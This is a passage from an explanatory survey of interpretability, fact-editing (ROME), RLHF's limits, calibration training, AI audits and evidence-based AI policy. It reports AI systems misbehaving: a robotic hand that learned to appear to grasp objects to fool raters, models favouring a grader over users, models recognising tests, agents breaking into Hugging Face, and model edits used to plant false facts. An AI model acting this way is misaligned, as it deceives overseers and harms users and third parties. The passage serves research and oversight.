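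MAIA sometimes looked only for evidence that confirmed its first guess, or drew conclusions from too few images. Its image tools also did not always follow instructions. The group says that people still need to supervise MAIA, and that its failure to find a problem does not show there is none.

Later comparisons have been less favourable. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how well descriptions matched a neuron's activations, including weak ones, across all images. On a scale where 1 is perfect, MAIA averaged 0.12, and two simpler methods scored 0.16 and 0.19. Two of the researchers had developed both of those methods, but the measure is reasonable, since a description based on the strongest activations can be too specific. MAIA was also expensive, at about $65 for 100 neurons in one of the models. Network Dissection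 and MILAN scored too low in an automated screening to be included in the human study. People still use MAIA, and *AnyBottle* (2026), for example, runs a compact version for up to 25 rounds per concept.

AI agents that explain models may benefit less than expected from designing their own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, a project led from the Technion in Israel with CSAIL coauthors, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to explain parts of language models that human researchers had already studied. An agent that designed its own experiments did about as well as the same model given a fixed set of results. Parkhamchuk and Payne also found no gain when they let an agent run experiments to explain features of language models.

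Haklay and colleagues then found that Claude could recite one of the published answers from memory, including the exact components. Its accuracy fell sharply when the team replaced most of the experimental results with noise, so it was also using those results. But a test based on published findings is no longer enough to show that an agent worked out the answer itself.

### Editing a stored fact

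If researchers understand how a model stores a fact, they should be able to change that fact and little else. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) tried this with a method called ROME. Kevin Meng of CSAIL and David Bau, by then at Northeastern, led the work.

The models they studied are transformers, the standard design for language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. To find where a fact matters, the team used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

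1. In the normal run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the saved activations at one word and one layer.

The effect of those activations is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at the last part of the subject's name, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At that position, the feed-forward parts had a much larger effect than attention (at most 6.6 points, against 1.6).

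The team therefore treated a feed-forward part in a middle layer as a memory. Its second weight matrix, $W$, receives a vector $k$ that identifies the subject, called the key, and produces a vector $v = Wk$ that carries facts about the subject, called the value. Moving the Space Needle to Paris requires a new value for the old key. ROME computes the key $k_*$ by averaging activations over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model say "Paris" without changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally it changes the matrix:

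$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the value the team wants and the value the matrix currently gives. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which keys are common, and including it in the formula keeps changes to other memories as small as possible. In the simplest case, where $C$ has no effect, any key at right angles to $k_*$ still gives its old value. The change is "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

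The team tested ROME on thousands of false facts. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and how often it still gave the right answer a higher probability for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| Version of GPT-2 XL | New answer, original wording | New answer, reworded prompt | Right answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
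| Unedited | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for Seattle's landmark. Volunteers found the edited model's writing somewhat less fluent than that of a model fine-tuned under tight limits. A follow-up method, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers and can insert up to 10,000 facts at once in models with 6 and 20 billion weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

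*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested ROME on 652 facts in GPT-J, the smaller of those two models, and found that edits did not work best in the layers where causal tracing showed the strongest effect for the fact being edited. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME worked well in nearly every layer tested, including layers where tracing found little. These results are evidence against the idea that causal tracing finds where a fact is stored and ROME rewrites it there.

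Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, which can hide the lack of a link for individual facts. ROME remains an effective editor, but a successful edit does not show that the model stored the original fact at the edited location. The new value might override information stored elsewhere.

Other researchers found side effects that the original tests had missed. Roi Cohen and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing one fact often fails to update others that follow from it. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues used ROME and MEMIT to make many edits one after another. The models gradually lost earlier edits, then suddenly lost most of their abilities. A single ROME edit could also ruin a model, and Gupta's group traced many of these collapses to a fixable flaw in how the original code computed the key.

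An attacker can also use editing to plant false information in an open-weight model with little effort. But the simple form of ROME's update can reveal the edit, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses it to identify which layer someone edited and what kind of fact they changed.

### Do models report what they represent?

A researcher can ask a language model whether a statement is true, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the model's activations. Probes are sometimes more accurate than the model's own answers, and some researchers concluded that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), by Kevin Liu, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Andreas, found that the probe's advantage often came from better calibration rather than a larger number of correct, high-confidence answers. The probe's probabilities were closer to how often it was right, while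 the model's answers to uncertain questions were overconfident. In other cases, each method did better on different questions, and combining them improved accuracy. A disagreement between probe and answer is therefore weak evidence of deception unless both are confident.

Andreas's group has since tried to train models to report on themselves more accurately. One approach changes the reward in reinforcement learning. Models that learn to reason often get 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wild guess costs nothing. Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence $q$ along with its answer, and used the reward

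$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$ and a wrong one earns $0 - 0.9^2 = -0.81$. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward works out as $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it says 0.6, but only 0.27 if it says 0.9. The best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its probability honestly.

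On questions that require combining facts from several documents, this training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03, with almost no loss of accuracy. But a well-calibrated model's explanation of how it reached its answer can still be false.

Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) addressed that problem in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used existing interpretability methods to produce tens of thousands of example explanations, such as what a feature responds to or which words in the input affected the output. They then fine-tuned models on these examples, and the models could explain new cases directly. A model generally explained itself better than a different model explained it, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that a model can make some use of its access to its own activations. However, the training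 examples came from imperfect methods, and a model could learn to repeat their mistakes.

### Learning from examples and data

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, without changing their weights. In 2022, Ekin Akyürek, Andreas and colleagues asked what procedure the models use to do this. They trained small transformers on problems where the answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, and compared the predictions with those of standard methods. Shallow models behaved like one step of gradient descent, the method used to train them, while deeper models behaved more like exact statistical solutions. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues argued in 2023 that the resemblance to gradient descent does not hold for language models trained on ordinary text.

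Madry's lab has studied how particular training examples affect a model. For Datamodels (2022), the lab trained hundreds of thousands of classifiers on random subsets of a dataset and fitted a simple formula that predicts a classifier's output from the examples in its training set. TRAK (2023) estimates similar effects from a handful of trained models by treating each one as approximately linear. ContextCite (2024) estimates which sentences in a prompt led a chatbot to make a statement by removing random groups of sentences a few dozen times and measuring how much less likely the statement becomes. This can expose an instruction planted in a web page, but a sentence that influenced an answer does not necessarily support it.

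In 2024, Phillip Isola's group proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large models are converging on one way of representing the world, whatever data they learn from. The group tested this on captioned pictures by checking whether the pictures an image model represents most similarly have captions that a language model also represents most similarly. Agreement increased as language models improved. If the hypothesis is right, methods for interpreting one model might work on others. The main objection is that pictures and text contain different information, so their representations cannot fully converge. Agreement also reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and the group acknowledged that it was unclear how to interpret that number.

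### Can the tools find planted flaws?

In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 essay series, Casper argued that researchers too often accept explanations because they look convincing. He wanted them to judge a tool as an engineer would, by whether it helps someone find or fix a fault. Since nobody has a full list of the faults in a real model, one solution is to plant some and see whether people can find them with the tool.

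In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, with triggers that included small patches, picture styles and ordinary objects such as forks. They first tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that affected a decision. These tools often failed to highlight the trigger even when the researchers supplied an image containing it, which is help a real investigator would not have.

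They also tested tools that generate images to show what a network responds to, without needing an example of the trigger. With the best tool, people picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A public competition in 2024 used the same 12 trojans, and the four entries featured in its report set a new record. Casper and the other organisers still concluded that it was difficult to help people diagnose trojans reliably.

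The test is limited because a planted trojan has a single clear trigger, whereas a fault from ordinary training may be spread over many weak associations. The multiple-choice format also reveals part of the answer. Still, few of the tools described above have passed even this test. MILAN's text neurons and MAIA's dog backgrounds come closest to doing so, but in both cases the researchers knew about the fault beforehand.

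*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) tests a later agent from the MAIA group on a harder version of the task. The agent keeps most of MAIA's tools but uses a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it checks its own conclusions and starts again if they fail. The group built 130 image models that each relied on some irrelevant attribute, such as the background, and the agent identified these attributes more accurately when it checked its conclusions. It also reported similar faults in two widely used image models, where nobody had planted any.

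## What should AI be trained to do, and how can outsiders check it?

Calling something a fault in a model assumes a view of what the model should do. For chatbots, much of that view comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From opinions to a score

RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of a model's outputs and choosing the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give every output a score $r$. The gap between two scores should predict how often people prefer one output to the other:

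$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any gap into a probability, and a gap of zero gives 50%. In the last step, reinforcement learning trains the original model to produce high-scoring outputs, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Without the penalty, models often drift into nonsense that scores well.

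If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the fitted gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Although this gap is small, a model that only maximised its score would choose A every time, because any gap above zero makes A the higher-scoring answer. Its answers would not reflect the preference of the 40% who prefer B.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey led by Casper and Harvard's Xander Davies, lists 23 problems of this kind. It classes 13 as tractable and ten as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would require a method other than RLHF. The table gives examples.

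| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Raters make careless mistakes or do not represent the public | People cannot judge very hard tasks well, and a model can mislead them |
| Reward model | Testing a reward model is slow and expensive | One score cannot represent a diverse society, and outputs can score well without being good |
| Trained model | Attackers can still make it misbehave, and its outputs become less varied | It can learn the wrong goal from correct rewards, and the best strategy often involves gaining power |

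Earlier experiments had already shown some of these problems. In one, people who saw only a 2D image trained a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight so that it only appeared to grasp the object. In another, raters with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Comparisons also don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose raters always value A at 1, but value B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest. A wins 60% of comparisons, even though B is worth 4 on average.

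The case for calling a problem "fundamental" is stronger for some problems than for others. If one group prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, no single score can match both rankings, even with better data. The claim about power-seeking rests on mathematical results about optimal agents, and real language models are not optimal. The risk that a model will learn the wrong goal from correct rewards also exists in other kinds of training. Casper and colleagues recommend combining RLHF with safeguards that fail in different ways, though they admit that such safeguards may be hard to find.

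Developers now also base rewards on results that a program can check, such as the answer to a maths problem. This avoids careless raters, but a model can still learn to please whatever assigns the score. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has studied this with OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that their joint work showed that models can increasingly put a grader's preferences above a user's instructions as reinforcement learning goes on.

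### Making room for minority views

In practice the penalty for leaving the starting point saves very little of the minority view. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, a paper written entirely at CSAIL, worked out how little. If a share $p$ of people prefer A, the best model under RLHF chooses between A and B with odds of

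$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, which developers usually set between 0.01 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model with no preference, a 60% majority gets its answer 98% of the time. If the majority is 80%, the other answer appears about one time in a million.

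The penalty does two jobs at once. It rewards varied outputs, and it discourages outputs that the starting model would find unlikely. The group's remedy is to give each job its own strength:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The term $H(\pi)$ measures the variety of the outputs, and $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ measures how unlikely they are under the starting model. Setting $\alpha = \beta$ gives ordinary RLHF. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, the model gives the 60% majority's answer 88% of the time at $\alpha = 0.2$, 69% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and exactly 60% at $\alpha = 1$.

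The researchers tested this on models with 7 billion weights. The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the "temperature", which makes unlikely words more likely at each step and soon produces gibberish. The new method gave a better trade-off between variety and quality on all nine combinations of measures they tried. It also helped with hard school maths problems when the model had many attempts, matching in 84 attempts what standard training achieved in 128. Standard training did better on easy and medium problems.

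However, Slocum and colleagues recommend a middle value of $\alpha$ rather than full proportional representation, because quality fell at high values. One likely reason is that raters in their main dataset disagreed 37% of the time, often by mistake. The method cannot distinguish mistakes from real differences in values, and favouring the majority cancels out some of the mistakes. The method also represents only the people who did the rating. A user who asks one question sees only one answer, so a model that gives the minority view 40% of the time may serve that user worse than one that describes both views every time.

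Even measuring whose views a model reflects is hard. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave models the kind of survey questions that researchers use to compare models' views with those of different cultures. The results changed so much with the format of the questions that they are weak evidence of any stable cultural leaning.

### A field test on social media

Social media feeds have a similar problem, since platforms rank posts largely by expected clicks and viewing time, which are poor substitutes for what is good for users or society. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) tested some alternatives on real feeds. The University of California, Berkeley, led the project, and Hadfield-Menell is one of 44 authors, so CSAIL deserves only a small part of the credit.

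The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the normal feed or one of five new ranking systems. One system moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

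Taken together, the new systems reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which would undo roughly two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the United States. The two systems described above had the largest effects, at 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations, and were the only ones whose individual effects were statistically significant.

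Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less divisive feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, though, and the researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

These effects are small, and the hostility result passed only the usual 5% significance threshold in a study with ten main outcomes. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, whereas most people use social media on phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people would then have reason to write different posts. That is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

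### Who notices when the AI is wrong?

Human feedback and human oversight both depend on people recognising bad answers. A study of skin disease diagnosis, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, suggests that their ability to do so depends heavily on who they are. Researchers showed primary care doctors and people without medical training medical images with an AI prediction, and sometimes an explanation (Zewe, 2026, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

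AI help made the untrained participants more accurate, but largely because they deferred to it. They trusted a language model's explanations whether or not they were correct, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong advice did not mislead the doctors in the same way, and they did best with a prediction and no explanation. Explanations are therefore a poor general safeguard, and a developer who collects ratings from non-experts may reward answers that merely sound convincing.

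The study is from MIT but apparently not from CSAIL. Its lead author, Orson Xu, is at Columbia University, and Zewe lists several MIT affiliations for the senior MIT researcher, Marzyeh Ghassemi, without mentioning CSAIL.

### What does an auditor need to see?

If ordinary users cannot be relied on to catch errors, outside specialists might catch them. In early 2024, most outside auditors of leading models had only black-box access, meaning they could send prompts and read the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued that this was not enough. Casper and Harvard's Carson Ezell led the paper, and Hadfield-Menell was a co-author.

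"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" distinguishes three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor only query a model and see its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and activations and fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding information, such as training data, code and the company's own test results. An auditor checking whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to a user's politics may find cases by prompting it, but finding none proves little, because there are too many possible prompts to try. If no classifier can recover the user's politics from the model's activations, that is better evidence that the answers do not depend on them, though it is not conclusive, since the classifier may be too simple. The tampering tests of 2025 gave experimental support to the argument that auditors need more than black-box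 access.

Another 2024 paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defends black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. Auditors can easily question an AI system repeatedly, and the answers show how it behaves, whatever is happening inside. This argument is compatible with the case for deeper access, but it assumes that a model behaves the same way in an audit as in ordinary use. That assumption has become harder to defend because models can sometimes recognise a test.

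Companies worry that auditors might leak trade secrets, or weights that criminals could misuse. Casper and colleagues proposed three kinds of protection:

- **Technical:** auditors run their tests through an interface that never lets them copy the weights. Some test results could still help someone reconstruct the weights, so a third party would have to settle disputes about particular requests.
- **Physical:** auditors work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites.
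- **Legal:** confidentiality contracts and rules on conflicts of interest bind AI auditors as they already bind financial ones.

They also pointed out that companies regularly hire researchers from one another, so employees may be a greater risk than auditors.

### Auditors inside the companies

Companies have since moved some way towards this. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders should work inside companies throughout development, and that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform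 Hugging Face. The essay links to the 2024 audit paper, but this is not independent support, because Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, co-wrote that paper.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The two arrangements differ considerably:

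| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors on site | Six people from METR | Teams from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Roughly what the company's own risk staff have | Limited to an agreed scope for each team |
| Publication | No company veto, but redactions in certain categories | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

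Syzov (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* that Anthropic's assessors have company laptops and office space, and may say publicly whether they think a redaction is justified. At OpenAI, six people from Apollo Research have four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Transluce, which Schwettmann co-founded, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests.

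OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot falls short of the promise.

Anthropic's broader access soon showed a different weakness. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company could remove any non-public information from this study, whereas its October announcement had limited redactions to narrow categories. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the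 UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The public must therefore trust METR instead of the company. That is an improvement, because METR has less reason to play down a problem, but Anthropic granted the access voluntarily and no law stops it from withdrawing it.

### What companies publish

Most AI products get much less scrutiny than this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers disclose about agents, AI systems that can carry out tasks with little supervision. A team at the University of Cambridge led this edition, and Casper, who led the first, is a senior author.

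The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to plan and act largely by itself, change things in its surroundings and handle loosely worded tasks. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming. Finally, it needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 internet searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

The team looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. For 25 agents, the developer had published no results from internal safety tests, and only three agents had documented testing by a third party. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had it in one. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of 30 replied with substantive comments.

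The index records what was public at the end of 2025, so a company with a blank entry may still have done testing. But a customer or regulator cannot tell whether it did.

### Should governments wait for evidence?

This lack of information matters for regulation because many people in industry and government say that AI policy should be "evidence-based". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, David Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is essential but warn against demanding too much of it before acting. Companies control much of the evidence and choose what to release, and familiar harms are easier to measure than new ones. They also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules, including model registration, independent risk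 assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

There is a serious case for waiting. Early rules can aim at the wrong target and are hard to repeal, and large companies can afford compliance costs that might ruin a small competitor. For instance, a 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. By late 2024, developers were getting large improvements by using more computation when a model answers, which the threshold did not count. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because cigarette makers hid evidence that already existed, while nobody yet has good evidence about some AI risks.

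These objections are strongest against bans and detailed technical standards. They are weaker against a duty to report, which is less burdensome and easier to change. Waiting will also produce little evidence if companies can keep it to themselves. Reporting still has drawbacks: it takes work, and a government could collect thousands of documents that nobody has the expertise to read.

CSAIL's FutureTech group has tried to catalogue the AI risks that people have already identified. Its AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery led with collaborators elsewhere, began in 2024 with 777 risks taken from 43 earlier documents and had grown to more than 1,700 by the end of 2025. One taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it is caused before or after the system goes into use. The other sorts the risks into seven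 subject areas, including discrimination, misinformation, misuse and failures of the AI system itself. The group also studies economic effects. In 2024 it estimated that only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks that AI could do went to tasks that employers would save money by automating at the prices of the time.

A regulator can use the repository to find kinds of harm that a draft law has overlooked, but the number of entries in a category doesn't indicate how likely those harms are. A danger mentioned in ten documents can appear ten times, and an entry for a rare catastrophe counts the same as one for a daily nuisance. Estimating likelihood would require records of how often systems fail and how many people use them, and companies hold most of those records.
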